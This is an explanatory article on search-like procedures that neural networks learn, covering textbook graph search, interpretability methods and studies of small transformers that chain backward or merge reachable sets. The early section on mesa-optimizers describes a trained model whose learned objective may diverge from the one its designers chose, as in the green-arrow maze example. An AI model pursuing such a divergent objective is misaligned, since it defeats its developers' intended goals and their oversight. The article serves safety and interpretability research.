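# Search-like procedures learned by neural networks that match no textbook algorithm

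## Search algorithms, mesa-optimizers and how a network's computation is read

Some neural networks learn during training to solve problems that programmers usually solve with search, which broadly means finding an answer by considering alternatives and keeping those that meet a goal or score well. Textbook search algorithms include breadth-first search and Monte Carlo tree search, but nobody programmed these into the networks. Researchers who examined the networks' internal computations found procedures that resemble search but match no textbook algorithm step for step. The cases include small networks that find paths in trees and graphs, an agent that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban, the move-choosing network of a chess engine, and language models that choose a rhyme word before writing the line that leads to it. Most of these networks are small, learned a single task, and are still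 only partly understood.

AI safety researchers care about learned search because of an argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues used the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself runs an optimization process, and asked what such a model would optimize for. Whether a network qualifies depends on what it computes internally and on how strictly one defines "search", which is disputed.

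### One small graph, searched by hand

An example directed graph has eight vertices, including the start S and the goal G. Its edges are S→A, S→B, A→C, A→D, B→E, D→G, E→F and F→G. C is a dead end. Two routes reach the goal, S–A–D–G with three edges and S–B–E–F–G with four.

Each vertex stands for a state the agent could be in, and each edge stands for an action that takes it from one state to another. The agent searches a representation of the world, so it can find its whole sequence of actions before carrying out the first.

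One loop covers most graph searches, and the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* sets it out in *A Generic Searching Algorithm*. The program keeps a frontier, the vertices it has discovered but not yet expanded. (Strictly, the textbook's version stores the whole path to each of them, so that it can return a route at the end.) It takes one item off the frontier and applies the goal test: is this G? If so, it stops and returns the path. If not, it expands the vertex, which means looking up every vertex one edge further on and adding those to the frontier. Then it goes round again, until it finds the goal or the frontier is empty. The loop leaves open which item to take next, and that choice defines the search strategy. Breadth-first search always takes the item that has waited longest:

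| Taken from the frontier | Goal? | Added | Frontier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | no | A, B | A, B |
| A | no | C, D | B, C, D |
| B | no | E | C, D, E |
| C | no | nothing | D, E |
| D | no | G | E, G |
| E | no | F | G, F |
| G | yes | | F |

G joined the frontier when the program expanded D, but the program only recognised it as the goal two turns later. This delay is deliberate because, when edges have different weights, a heavy edge may lead straight to the goal while a lighter route is still on the frontier. Breadth-first search considers paths in order of their number of edges, so the first route it returns has the fewest possible. In this example, that order led the program to expand B, C and E, which contributed nothing to the answer.

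### How the other textbook algorithms differ

Depth-first search differs only in taking the newest item on the frontier instead of the oldest. From S, it might follow B, E and F and return the four-edge route without expanding A. If it went through A to C first, it would hit the dead end, back up and continue from D.

A* uses a heuristic function h(n), which estimates the remaining cost from vertex n to the goal. More generally, a heuristic is any rule that often gives the right answer without working through the alternatives. At each step, A* takes the path p with the lowest f(p) = cost(p) + h(p), the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost. The same textbook's *Informed (Heuristic) Search* has a proof that the first route A* returns is a lowest-cost one, provided that h never overestimates, that edge costs stay above some positive number and that no vertex has more than a fixed number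 of neighbours. With a perfect estimate on the graph above, A* would expand S, A and D and then take G, leaving B unexpanded on the frontier. Estimates are rarely perfect, and the textbook's worked example includes a vertex that looks close to the goal but has no path to it. A* takes that vertex, finds no neighbours and drops it.

Backward chaining starts from the goal, G, and finds the vertices that lead to it, D and F. It then finds that A leads to D and that S leads to A, which completes the chain. It never visits C, but it needs a way to look up edges in reverse. Searching backward helps when fewer edges lead into a vertex than out of it. In a tree, every vertex below the root has exactly one parent, so the walk back from the goal involves no choices.

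Bidirectional search works from both the start and the goal until the two frontiers meet. On the example graph, one round from each end gives {A, B} and {D, F}, and the edge A→D joins them. *More Sophisticated Search*, from an earlier edition of the textbook, gives the running times. If every vertex has b neighbours in either direction and the goal is k edges away, breadth-first search takes time proportional to b^k and bidirectional search takes time proportional to 2b^(k/2). For b = 10 and k = 6, these values are 1,000,000 and 2,000. The difficulty is ensuring that the frontiers meet and that the joined path is a shortest one. A related method, island-driven search, picks intermediate points in advance, such as the lift between two floors of a building, then solves each stretch separately and joins them. It is probably the closest method in the textbook to path merging, which joins stored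 stretches of path that overlap and recurs in the trained networks.

Value iteration gives every state a value and revises all the values in sweeps, without keeping a frontier. Each sweep uses the values for k remaining steps to compute the values for k+1 (*Decision Processes*, in the same textbook, gives the equations for the general case, where actions have uncertain outcomes). In this example, a vertex's value is the number of edges left to G, so G starts at 0 and every other vertex starts at infinity. The first sweep sets D and F to 1, the second sets A and E to 2, the third sets S and B to 3, and C stays at infinity permanently. The route then goes from each vertex to the neighbour with the lowest value.

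Monte Carlo tree search suits games whose tree of possible continuations is too large to search completely. In each round, the program starts at the current position and follows moves that have scored well or been tried only a few times. It then adds a new position to the tree, estimates its value and uses the estimate to update the record of every move that led there. After many rounds, the program plays the move with the best record, usually the one it tried most. When Hubinger and colleagues wrote, the best programs for Go, chess and shogi combined a hard-coded search of this kind with learned heuristics.

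### The 2019 definition

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of candidates for those that score high on an objective that is "explicitly represented within the system". This definition has three parts, and a network could satisfy some without the rest. The system must have a search space, whose members may be outputs, plans, policies, strategies or something similar. It must also represent the objective internally; an observer's description of the system's apparent goal does not count. Finally, the system must produce its output because that candidate scored well on the objective. In breadth-first search, the candidates are paths from S, the objective is a crude pass-or-fail goal test, and the program returns the path that passes. In the 2019 paper, optimizers include planning algorithms and the learning algorithms that adjust a network's parameters.

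A lookup table with three entries (at S go to A, at A go to D, at D go to G) yields the same route as breadth-first search, but it is not an optimizer because it considers no alternatives. In the terms of *Search*, a set of Berkeley course slides by Klein and Abbeel, the table would be a reflex agent, which acts on how the world is, whereas a planning agent decides by the predicted consequences of its actions. The 2019 paper gives the example of a bottle cap. It keeps water in the bottle very well, but the designer did the optimizing by picking that shape from among possible tools. Image classifiers are generally not optimizers either, although training optimizes them for low error.

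If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, there are two optimizers. The base optimizer, normally some form of gradient descent, adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to improve its score on a base objective that the programmers chose. The mesa-optimizer is the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", below instead of above). The objective it searches by is called the mesa-objective. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective, which is whatever produced good results in training, so it may differ from the base objective. The safety arguments start from this possible difference.

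Evan Hubinger argued in an interview on the podcast AXRP that a network's internal structure matters even though gradient descent responds only to its outputs. Suppose a model trains on small mazes that always have a green arrow at the exit. A model that seeks the exit and a model that seeks green arrows behave identically on these mazes, and differ only in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle. Similarly, a model with an internal objective and a model made of many separate heuristics can behave the same throughout training and then generalise very differently.

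This choice makes the definition hard to apply. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) states that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and that with the interpretability tools of the time it would be hard to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimizer. When asked in the interview how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said that he had no idea, but guessed that most were not.

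### Why look for known algorithms, and why they may not be there

Textbook algorithms give researchers hypotheses about what to look for when examining a network's millions of numbers. If a network runs breadth-first search, its internal state should contain something like a frontier that moves outward one edge at a time. If it runs value iteration, its internal state should contain a number for every state in the problem, with correct values spreading from the goal.

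Hubinger and colleagues gave reasons to expect neural networks to learn search. They argued that a model that searches can adapt to an instance it has never seen, whereas fixed heuristics have to cover every instance in advance. They also argued that a general maze-solving program is shorter than turn-by-turn instructions for one sufficiently long maze, so a training process that favours simple solutions might arrive at the general program. And they thought that a plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn "something like a tree search".

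A network that learns to search need not learn a textbook algorithm, because gradient descent rewards good outputs whatever internal procedure produces them. People designed textbook algorithms to be readable and provably correct, and these algorithms suit a processor that handles one item at a time and loops until it is done. A trained network does a great deal in parallel, has a limited number of consecutive steps, and only needs to be right nearly always. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) adds that gradient descent moves by small improvements, so it may never reach an algorithm that helps only once most of its parts are in place. The paper also notes that a tight limit on running time favours heuristics worked out during training over search at run time. A network can also mix methods. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann,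 Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes one that combines backward chaining, path merging and a fallback heuristic.

A researcher who finds familiar parts in a network may still misread them. Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, described a deliberately silly program to Hubinger. Its variable "my_utility" holds the length of a path, and its function "my_maximizer" actually minimizes, so the program finds the shortest path. A researcher with tools for reading only the labels would get the objective backwards. Hubinger agreed that the program's real objective was the reverse of the labelled one, and said that trained models could likewise contain red herrings and things built in strange ways.

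### Transformers and recurrent networks

All but one of the networks in the cases above are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes its input as a sequence of tokens, which may be pieces of words, vertices of a graph or squares of a chessboard. It turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers (128 of them in the model that Brinkmann and colleagues studied), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: every position scores the others for relevance, converts the scores into weights and takes in a weighted mix of what those positions hold. The other part, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to what is already there. In symbols, the vector for token *i* after layer ℓ is

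$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where *a* is the output of attention and *m* that of the MLP. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer the network converts the vector into a score, or logit, for each possible output, and the logits into probabilities.

Attention is good at lookups because its weights depend on what the positions contain. A position that holds G can pick out an edge ending in G wherever that edge appears in the input. Language models and many small path-finding models let each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. If the input writes the edge A→D as the token A followed by the token D, then of those two positions, only D's can hold the whole edge.

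A forward pass is one run from input to output. The biggest mismatch between a transformer and the textbook search loop is that the transformer has a fixed number of layers, while the loop repeats until the frontier is empty. Six layers allow at most six successive rounds of attention, although each round acts on all positions at once. A language model can take more steps by writing out intermediate results and reading them back in. Brinkmann and colleagues deliberately ruled this out, so their model has to work out each next vertex of the path within a single pass.

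A recurrent network applies the same layers at every time step and carries part of its internal state forward. It can therefore run a learned procedure many times, like a loop, with each run continuing from where the last one stopped. Hubinger and colleagues listed this kind of memory among the features that make mesa-optimizers more likely, because the network can keep intermediate results and doesn't have to finish the computation in one step.

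Both kinds of network have parameters and activations. Training sets the parameters, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, and researchers read and alter them.

### Probes, patching, ablation and causal scrubbing

Suppose a network takes the eight-vertex graph as input and outputs A, the first step of the shortest route. Does it compute which vertices can reach the goal?

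A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the network's activations to predict some fact, here whether a given vertex can reach G. If the probe succeeds on graphs it was not trained on, the activations contain the fact in an easily readable form. Training the same probe on the activations of an earlier layer gives a baseline and shows where in the network the information first appears. Even when a probe succeeds, later layers may not use the information. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the network may encode it in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect.

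To find out about use one has to intervene. In activation patching the researcher prepares two inputs with different answers. The clean input is the graph as it stands, with the answer A. In the corrupted one the edge D→G becomes D→C, so that the only remaining route starts with B. The researcher stores the activations from the clean run, then runs the network on the corrupted graph and pastes in the stored activation of a single component. Brinkmann and colleagues measure the effect by the difference between two logits,

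$$LD(r, r') = \text{Logit}(r) - \text{Logit}(r')$$

with *r* the clean answer (A) and *r′* the corrupted one (B). If the difference jumps in favour of A, that component carries something that bears on the output. What it carries stays open. The activation might encode "D leads to the goal", or it might simply encode the finished answer "go to A", and either would swing the result.

Ablation removes a component by setting its activations to zero or to an average, or by replacing them with activations from an unrelated input. Researchers then test what the network can no longer do. A large drop in performance is evidence that the network relied on the component for that task, but only weak evidence about what the component does. Zeroing in particular can put the network into a state that it never enters in normal operation, so that some of the drop is an artefact. Ablation can also make a component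 that the network normally relies on look dispensable, because another component may compensate for its removal.

Causal scrubbing starts from a definite hypothesis about what an activation represents. Say the hypothesis is that a certain component records which vertex comes immediately before the goal on the shortest route. The researcher replaces its activation with one from a different graph in which that vertex is the same, though everything else may differ. If the hypothesis is right, the network should hardly notice. The score is

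$$L_{CS} = \frac{L_{scrubbed} - L_{random}}{L_{model} - L_{random}}$$

where each *L* is a loss, a measure of error: that of the network after the swaps, that of uniform guessing, and that of the intact network. With made-up losses of 0.3, 2.1 and 0.1, the score is 0.9, so the network has kept nine tenths of its advantage over guessing.

Brinkmann and colleagues reasonably regard this as stronger evidence than patching, because it tests a claim about what information a component carries, while patching tests only whether the component has an influence. A high score means that the hypothesised variable determines everything the network uses from the component, but the network may use only part of the information in that variable. A hypothesis that attributes a lot of information to a component passes easily, because it permits swaps only between nearly identical graphs. The score also applies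 only to the kind of input tested, so a description that accounts for short paths may fail on long ones.

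## Working backward from the goal: a transformer that finds paths in trees

Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed a transformer that finds paths in binary trees, where no vertex has more than two children. Each tree has 16 numbered vertices and 15 edges. The input lists the edges in shuffled order, then gives the goal, which is always a leaf (a vertex without children), and then the root. The network must output the path from the root down to the goal, one vertex at a time.

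A tree has only one path from the start to the goal, so breadth-first search and depth-first search would have produced identical training data. The network therefore did not copy its procedure from worked examples of a search.

The network has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 trees it had never seen. Memorisation can't explain that score, because the possible labelled trees outnumber the training set by many orders of magnitude. The difficult part is choosing the right branch at each fork, since at the root the network may have to choose between two children in a single forward pass when the goal is ten edges further down.

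### One vertex per layer

Removing the edge F→G from the eight-vertex graph used earlier leaves a small tree. The root S has children A and B, A has children C and D, D leads to G, and B leads through E to F. If the goal is G, the input ends with G followed by S, and the network predicts the next vertex from the last position, which holds S.

The first layer copies the first token of every edge into the position of the second, so that the token G in the edge D→G then carries the whole edge. It also copies the goal into the last position. Brinkmann and colleagues checked both with linear probes, scored by F1, which reaches 1 only if the probe finds every correct item and reports no false ones. A probe for the whole edge at its second token scored 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. At the edge's first token, the score stayed at 0.19, as expected in a network where no position can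 attend to later ones. For the goal at the last position, the score rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

From the second layer on, the attention heads act as what Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads. A deduction head finds the edge whose lower end matches the vertex reached so far and copies that edge's upper end into the current position. In the small tree, layer 2 goes from G to D, layer 3 from D to A and layer 4 from A to S. S is where the path currently stands, so the climb is complete and the later layers have nothing to add to it. The network outputs A, the vertex just below S on the chain. (The name plays on induction heads, which researchers had already found in language models. Given "A B … A", an induction head predicts B. Given "A B … B", a deduction head returns A.)

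After the network adds A to the path, the new last position receives the goal, and the network climbs from G again to output D. It repeats this climb for every vertex it outputs, whereas a hand-written backward-chaining program would find the chain once, store it and read it off in reverse.

The network uses one layer for preparation and the other five to climb the tree. The hypothesis is that the head in layer ℓ writes, at the last position, the vertex ℓ−1 edges above the goal. To test this with causal scrubbing, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same vertex at that height above the goal. When the goal was at most five edges away, the network kept close to 100% of its performance, which is strong evidence for the hypothesis.

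On longer paths, the same description held for the heads in the first four layers but not for those in the last two. After swaps in the last two layers, the network made confident wrong predictions, so the heads there must do something else when the goal is far away. For layer 2, Brinkmann and colleagues could also read the matching rule directly from the weights. The MLPs make that analysis difficult in later layers, so the claim that those heads do the same job rests mainly on the scrubbing.

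### Paths too long for the layers

An attention head operates at every position at once, so the heads that climb from the goal can also climb from other vertices at the same time, without extra layers. The network does this in spare positions that Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. Some are punctuation marks, and others are the first tokens of edges, which became redundant when layer 1 copied their content elsewhere. Each register token receives a vertex in layer 1. The following layers climb from that vertex, and by layer 4 the token holds a short stretch of path.

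Each register token has a preferred label for its starting vertex, which depends on the token's position in the input and is fixed by the learned weights. The token at position 36, for example, usually starts from the vertex labeled 6, unless that vertex is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the edge list. The paper calls the choice of starting vertex random, and a fixed label does amount to a random place in the tree, since the labels are scattered differently in every tree. The choice can't depend on the goal, because the goal comes after the edge list and register tokens have access only to what precedes them.

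Merging takes place at the last position. In the paper's illustration, the climb from the goal has stored B→C→G there, while a register token holds A→E→B. The two stretches share B, so the last position can take in the register token's stretch and move from B up to A in one go. (Six layers could climb these four edges without help. The example only shows the join.)

One of the real trees in the paper's appendix shows why the network needs this. Its root, 9, has two long branches:

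- 9→7→8→14→4→3→2
- 9→1→5→13→15→0→6→12→10→11

The goal is node 11, nine edges below the root. Layers 2 to 4 take the last position from 11 up to 10, 12 and 6. If the last two layers only continued the climb, they would add 0 and 15, and the network still couldn't determine whether to begin with 7 or 1. Suppose that one register token started at 6 and climbed to 0, 15 and 13, and that another started at 13 and climbed to 5, 1 and 9. Layer 5 can then attach the first stretch at 6, and layer 6 can attach the second at 13, which gives the answer 1. These two starting points are invented, chosen so that the stretches connect. Starting points that don't line up this way leave a gap in the path.

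In one of two experiments that support this account, a linear probe on the register tokens after layer 4 recovered the stored stretches with an F1 score of 92.82 out of 100. Brinkmann and colleagues derived the probe's target stretches from the network's own attention patterns, so this high score confirms only that the activations contain the vertices the heads attended to.

To test whether the network uses the stretches stored in the register tokens, Brinkmann and colleagues overwrote those tokens after layer 4 with activations from other trees, at forks where the network had to choose a branch. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, hardly any at five, and a clear effect beyond that. The dependence on length is the most convincing part of the result, because a general disturbance from foreign activations would presumably have hurt short paths too. However, the patched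 network still had some preference for the right answer on long paths, so something besides the stored stretches contributes.

The arrangement resembles island-driven search, in which a programmer picks islands that the route is likely to pass through. The network's starting points are arbitrary, however, so many of its stretches lie on branches that don't lead to the goal.

It also falls well short of what six layers could do in principle. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, analysed chains of linked pairs under simplified rules for how attention passes information along. They put the greatest number of steps that L attention layers can chain in one pass between

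$$2^{L-1}-1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{3^{L-1}-1}{2}$$

depending on the order in which the input lists the pairs. For six layers that is 31 to 121 steps, and no path in a tree with 16 vertices has more than 15 edges. The lower figure comes from joining at every layer. Each position combines its stretch with an adjoining one of the same length, so the stretches double. Programmers of parallel computers know a similar trick as pointer jumping. The tree network instead climbs singly for three layers and joins stretches only near the end. Tian and colleagues assume vectors large enough to hold everything a position collects, and 128 numbers may not be enough for that. Gradient descent may also simply have stopped at a solution that was good enough.

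Other small transformers also chain steps in parallel. *Understanding the Language Model to Solve the Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Problem* (2024) describes a four-layer network that handles four-step chains by doing two of the steps at once in its second layer. Tian and colleagues also trained a three-layer network that reached the maximum depth their analysis predicts.

### A fallback that avoids dead ends

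The remaining contribution on long paths comes from a heuristic in the last two layers. Their heads attend to the second token of every edge except those leaving the current vertex. Each edge they attend to lowers the logit of its child vertex and raises that of its parent. Vertices already on the path lower their own logits.

If every push counts as one point, a typical vertex elsewhere in the tree loses a point as a child and gains one as a parent, so it ends near zero. A leaf elsewhere loses a point but gains none, because it has no children. A child of the current vertex loses nothing, because the heads skip the edge that leads to it, and it gains a point for each child of its own. The highest scores therefore tend to go to children of the current vertex that are not leaves. At A in the small lettered tree, D scores one and C scores zero, so the heuristic correctly favours D. At the root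 of the numbered tree, the heuristic doesn't help, because 7 and 1 both have a child and get the same score.

Probes show that information about the current vertex's children appears late in the network. A probe for the children scored zero after layer 4, 47.88 after layer 5, and 98.20 after layer 6, and a probe for which children are leaves reached 95.76.

This crude rule works because the trees are small. A path of ten edges uses eleven of the 16 vertices and leaves five for all the side branches, so a wrong turn often leads straight to a leaf. Brinkmann and colleagues note that long paths in their data branch less, and these are the paths on which the network needs to guess. The same rule would help much less on larger, bushier trees.

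When the researchers repeated the causal scrubbing with the fallback included in the hypothesis, the network kept most of its performance across all path lengths. This result is weaker than the one for short paths because the new test did not alter what the last two heads brought in from the register tokens and from the second tokens of edges. The test indicates that the network needs little else from those heads, but it doesn't check what information they bring in from those tokens.

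### One ordering of the edges

The training lists were shuffled, but the whole analysis uses lists ordered from the lowest edges up to those at the root. A random shuffle would almost never produce that order. Brinkmann and colleagues report preliminary signs that the network works similarly on other orders, using different register tokens.

Order matters because a position can climb from D to A and onward only if the edge above A comes earlier in the list. When the lowest edges come first, the edge above any vertex comes after the edges below it, so the second token of an edge can't attend to the edge it would need next. Only positions near the end can attend to most of the tree. In the reverse order, every second token comes after its ancestors. Brinkmann and his co-authors say in their own summary of the work, *Finding backward chaining circuits in transformers*, that the network then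 climbs from all 15 of these positions. So the same weights, on the same task, need noticeably different descriptions depending on how the input orders the edges.

The summary lists other reasons for caution. The team focused mostly on a single network. Other networks trained in the same way had attention patterns that suggested something like register tokens, but not in exactly the same form. Using only one attention head per layer also probably pushed the network towards mechanisms that people can interpret.

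It is still unknown whether large language models contain anything similar. The team suggests that these models might prepare several partial plans in parallel and merge them in the last layers, which would let them plan further ahead in one forward pass than their number of layers implies. A commenter on *Finding backward chaining circuits in transformers* questioned whether the result would carry over, because the network reaches its full search depth only by using nearly every layer to climb the tree, and a network with many other tasks would have competing uses for those layers.

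### Why backward is easier to learn

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, used an even simpler tree. Several arms of equal length run out from a central start, and the goal is the tip of one of them. They point out that one can find the path either by examining every arm from the start and picking the one that ends at the goal, or by walking back from the goal along the only path there is and reversing the result.

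Their networks learned neither. They trained small transformers from scratch, fine-tuned a pretrained one (GPT-2 large), and tried Mamba, a recurrent design, with up to 200,000 examples. Accuracy on new graphs stayed near 1/d, where d is the number of arms, about the same as picking an arm at random. Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute this to next-token training, in which the network sees the correct earlier vertices while it learns to predict the next one. After the first step, only one edge leads outward, so the simple rule of following that edge fits nearly the whole path. Only the first step requires knowledge of the goal, and its training signal is all-or-nothing, because a backward walk with one wrong step is no better than a guess.

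When they had the networks output the path in reverse, from goal to start, even those trained from scratch solved the task. They write that in this direction "there is no planning required". The ordinary start-to-goal version is still used as a test case. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes standard next-token training as struggling with it, and inserts later parts of the path into the training sequences to address this.

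The network of Brinkmann and colleagues probably succeeded with ordinary next-token training because it learned from random binary trees, which have forks at all distances from the goal. A fork just above the goal needs one climb, the next one up needs two, and so on, so the training data contain easy exercises as well as hard ones. A graph with arms has only one fork, at the full distance from the goal. This is an inference from the two set-ups; neither team tested it.

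There is also a mathematical result for trees. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, studied a transformer with one layer that may write out its intermediate steps. For the path from goal to root, a single head suffices, and each step computes

$$\hat{o} = \begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \end{pmatrix} \text{softmax}\left(Y^{\top} B\, x\right)$$

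The columns of X hold the upper ends of the edges, the columns of Y hold the lower ends, x is the vertex reached last, and B is a matrix the network learns. Yang and colleagues proved that gradient descent, starting from zero, drives B towards a form in which the product is large for the edge whose lower end is x and small for all others. The softmax then puts nearly all the weight on that edge, so the output contains its upper end and the trained head is, in effect, a deduction head.

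For the path from root to goal, the construction uses two heads. One finds the next edge, and the other tracks the direction and switches it when the first head reaches the root, so the network writes the path backward and then forward. Gradient descent provably learns this too, and both solutions carry over to trees outside the training set. In a small experiment, networks trained only on perfectly regular binary trees also solved irregular trees whose vertices had up to three children. The proofs rely on idealised conditions, with orthogonal vectors for different vertices and several of the network's matrices fixed in advance.

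The theorems don't establish Yang and colleagues' claim that the forward task requires solving the backward one first because a parent may have several children. The network learns to go backward first because the training targets for the forward task already contain the backward path. The claim is also too strong in general, since breadth-first search goes from root to goal without a backward pass, and Bachmann and Nagarajan list examining every path as a legitimate solution. The proofs do show that gradient descent can easily learn the backward route when training supplies it step by step. Brinkmann's network also went backward, although it was trained without such targets.

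### Search, or lookup repeated

Brinkmann and his colleagues present the project as a study of how transformers perform graph search. The network looks up the parent of the goal G, then the parent of that vertex, and continues until it reaches the current vertex or runs out of layers. This is a poor example of search, even on the broad definition, because each vertex has only one parent and the network therefore has no alternatives to consider.

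*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) treats plain tree traversal as a simpler problem than backtracking search, which adds a policy for choosing the next branch and a way to detect conflicts early. Even plain depth-first traversal has to determine when it has visited all the children of a vertex, so that it can return to the parent. Climbing up from the goal doesn't require choosing a branch, keeping count of children, or turning back.

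A deduction head searches only in the sense that a person searches a phone book. It compares the current vertex with every edge in the list and selects the one that matches, whether or not that edge brings the path closer to completion. A definition of search loose enough to include this would include almost every attention head.

The task does contain choices, because the network has to output the path from the root down, and the tree forks in that direction. Working backward from the goal removes those choices. Finding that direction is a real achievement, but it happened during training, once for all trees. The trained network doesn't compare the two directions when it runs.

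The register tokens do hold alternatives. They store several stretches of path at once, most of them irrelevant, and the last position takes in those that connect with the chain from the goal. On a loose reading, generating and filtering candidates this way counts as search. It is a limited form, since the network generates the candidates independently of the goal and the filter only checks for overlap. In a tree, any stretch that leads upward from a vertex on the chain is part of the right path, so the network never has to rank the connecting stretches.

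Only the fallback scores the possible next moves against each other. It looks one step ahead and favors vertices that have children, a property that has little to do with the goal. The network thus compares moves only where it has failed to work out the route, which matters for any definition of search that requires both alternatives and a goal.

All of this depends on each vertex having a single parent. If two edges led into the same vertex, the head that Yang and colleagues describe would weight them equally and return a blend of the two parents. A network for general graphs has to choose one parent or keep track of both. Brinkmann and colleagues trained networks with four heads per layer to find paths in general directed graphs, but could not determine how they worked. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that transformers trained on such graphs keep track of both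 parents by storing a set of reachable vertices at each vertex and merging the sets.

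## Merging sets of reachable vertices: a transformer trained on graph search

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, first released in December 2024, Abulhair Saparov and his co-authors trained small transformers to find paths in directed graphs and worked out much of what the trained networks compute. A vertex in these graphs may have several parents, but the graphs are acyclic, so no path returns to a vertex it has left. Each input lists the edges in random order, followed by a start and a goal that the start can reach. The network outputs one vertex, which counts as correct if it comes next on any path from the start to the goal.

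The task is equivalent to proof search in a very simple logic. In one of the paper's examples, Alice is a mammal and the goal is to prove that she can shiver. If she is a mammal, she has fur and is warm-blooded; if she has fur, she sheds; if she is warm-blooded, she can shiver. The right next step is "Alice is warm-blooded", because "Alice has fur" leads only to shedding. The network must choose this step in a single forward pass.

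### Graphs that offer no shortcut

Saparov and colleagues measure the difficulty of an example by its look-ahead, the number of steps one has to search from the start to settle the choice:

$$L = \min\{|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\}$$

P is the path from the start to the goal, and the S_i are the paths from the start that share no other vertex with P. One can identify the right branch by following it until it reaches the goal, which takes |P| steps, or by following the wrong branches until they all end, which takes as many steps as the longest S_i. The look-ahead is the smaller of these two numbers. In the small lettered tree, one branch runs from S through A and D to G, and the other from S through B and E to F. Both have three edges, so the look-ahead is 3. If B were a dead end, the look-ahead would be 1.

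The team first generated graphs from what they call the naïve distribution. They put the vertices in a row, gave each up to four parents from the vertices to its left, and picked a start and a goal at random. Most of these graphs have a look-ahead of 1 or 2. In graphs of 41 vertices, look-aheads above 6 are possible but almost never occur. A network could get most examples right by checking whether a child of the start is the goal or has an edge to it. The network trained on these graphs did badly even at a look-ahead of 5, which occurred in its training data, but rarely.

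A second set of graphs had the star shape that Bachmann and Nagarajan used, with the goal at the tip of one arm. The network trained on stars did reasonably well on harder graphs but less well on the naïve ones, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks did no better than guessing. In the newer set-up, the number and length of the arms varied from graph to graph, so the data contained easy cases. The network also had to predict only the first step in each example, so it couldn't lower its error by learning to follow the only edge outward. Either difference, or the network's unrestricted attention, might explain the better result.

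The third set, the balanced distribution, makes every look-ahead equally common and removes the cues that the team could foresee. To generate an example with look-ahead L, a program does the following:

1. It builds a chain of L edges from the start to the goal.
2. It attaches at least one wrong chain to the start, with L or L+1 edges, so that no wrong branch ends before the right one reaches the goal.
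3. It adds a chain that leads into the start. Otherwise the start would be the only vertex without a parent.
4. It adds further vertices with up to three parents and three children each, and tends to connect them to vertices that already have many edges.

Without the last step, no vertex would have more than one parent, and a network could trace the path back from the goal without having to choose between parents, as the tree network does. The program also shuffles the vertex numbers. With 41 vertices, the maximum look-ahead is 20, because the start vertex and two 20-edge chains from it use all 41.

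The main network has six layers with one attention head each and trained on 883 million graphs of at most 41 vertices. The program generated new graphs throughout training and filtered out any that appeared in the test set. The paper gives the network's hidden dimension as 16, but the vectors must be longer, because the input has a separate coordinate for every possible token and for each of 128 positions. These separate coordinates probably make it easy to keep track of sets of vertices. Unlike the tree network, this one lets every position attend to every other, so an edge can receive information from edges anywhere in the list.

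The network trained on balanced graphs with look-aheads up to 20 was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph. A second network, trained only on look-aheads up to 12, also handled 13 and 14 but failed on anything longer.

### Sets that double

Saparov and colleagues propose that the network stores, at each vertex, a set of vertices reachable from it within a certain number of steps. In each layer, attention finds another vertex at the edge of that set and copies its set to the first vertex, which then holds the union of the two. This happens at all vertices at the same time, including those irrelevant to the route from start to goal.

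A chain of nine vertices, with edges 1→2, 2→3 and so on up to 8→9, shows how fast the sets can grow. The table tracks the set at vertex 1, assuming every merge uses the largest sets available.

| Layer | Set that vertex 1 takes in | Set at vertex 1 afterwards | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the end of its own edge, {2} | {1, 2} | 1 |
| 2 | {2, 3}, from vertex 2 | {1, 2, 3} | 2 |
| 3 | {3, 4, 5}, from vertex 3 | {1, …, 5} | 4 |
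| 4 | {5, …, 9}, from vertex 5 | {1, …, 9} | 8 |

Vertex 5 can supply a set that extends to 9 because it has been merging too, first with vertex 6 and then with vertex 7. After the first layer, three rounds of doubling are enough to reach vertex 9. Breadth-first search would need eight rounds because it moves its frontier along the chain one edge at a time. If the doubling continued, six layers would cover 32 steps.

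The tree network joined stored stretches of path only to supplement its climb from the goal. In this network, joining is the whole method.

Once the sets are complete, the network could find the answer by looking for a child of the start vertex whose set contains the goal. Each vertex could instead store the vertices that can reach it, in which case the answer is a child of the start vertex that appears in the goal's set.

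To find out which direction information moves in the trained networks, the team examined 100 graphs with look-ahead 9 and counted merges between vertices on the correct path. In the network trained on look-aheads up to 20, information flowed from the start towards the goal. A vertex mostly copied from the vertex one place before it on the path in layers 1 and 2, two places before it in layer 3, and four places before it in layer 4. These distances match those in the table but run in the opposite direction, so each vertex was collecting its ancestors. This is the paper's most direct evidence of doubling.

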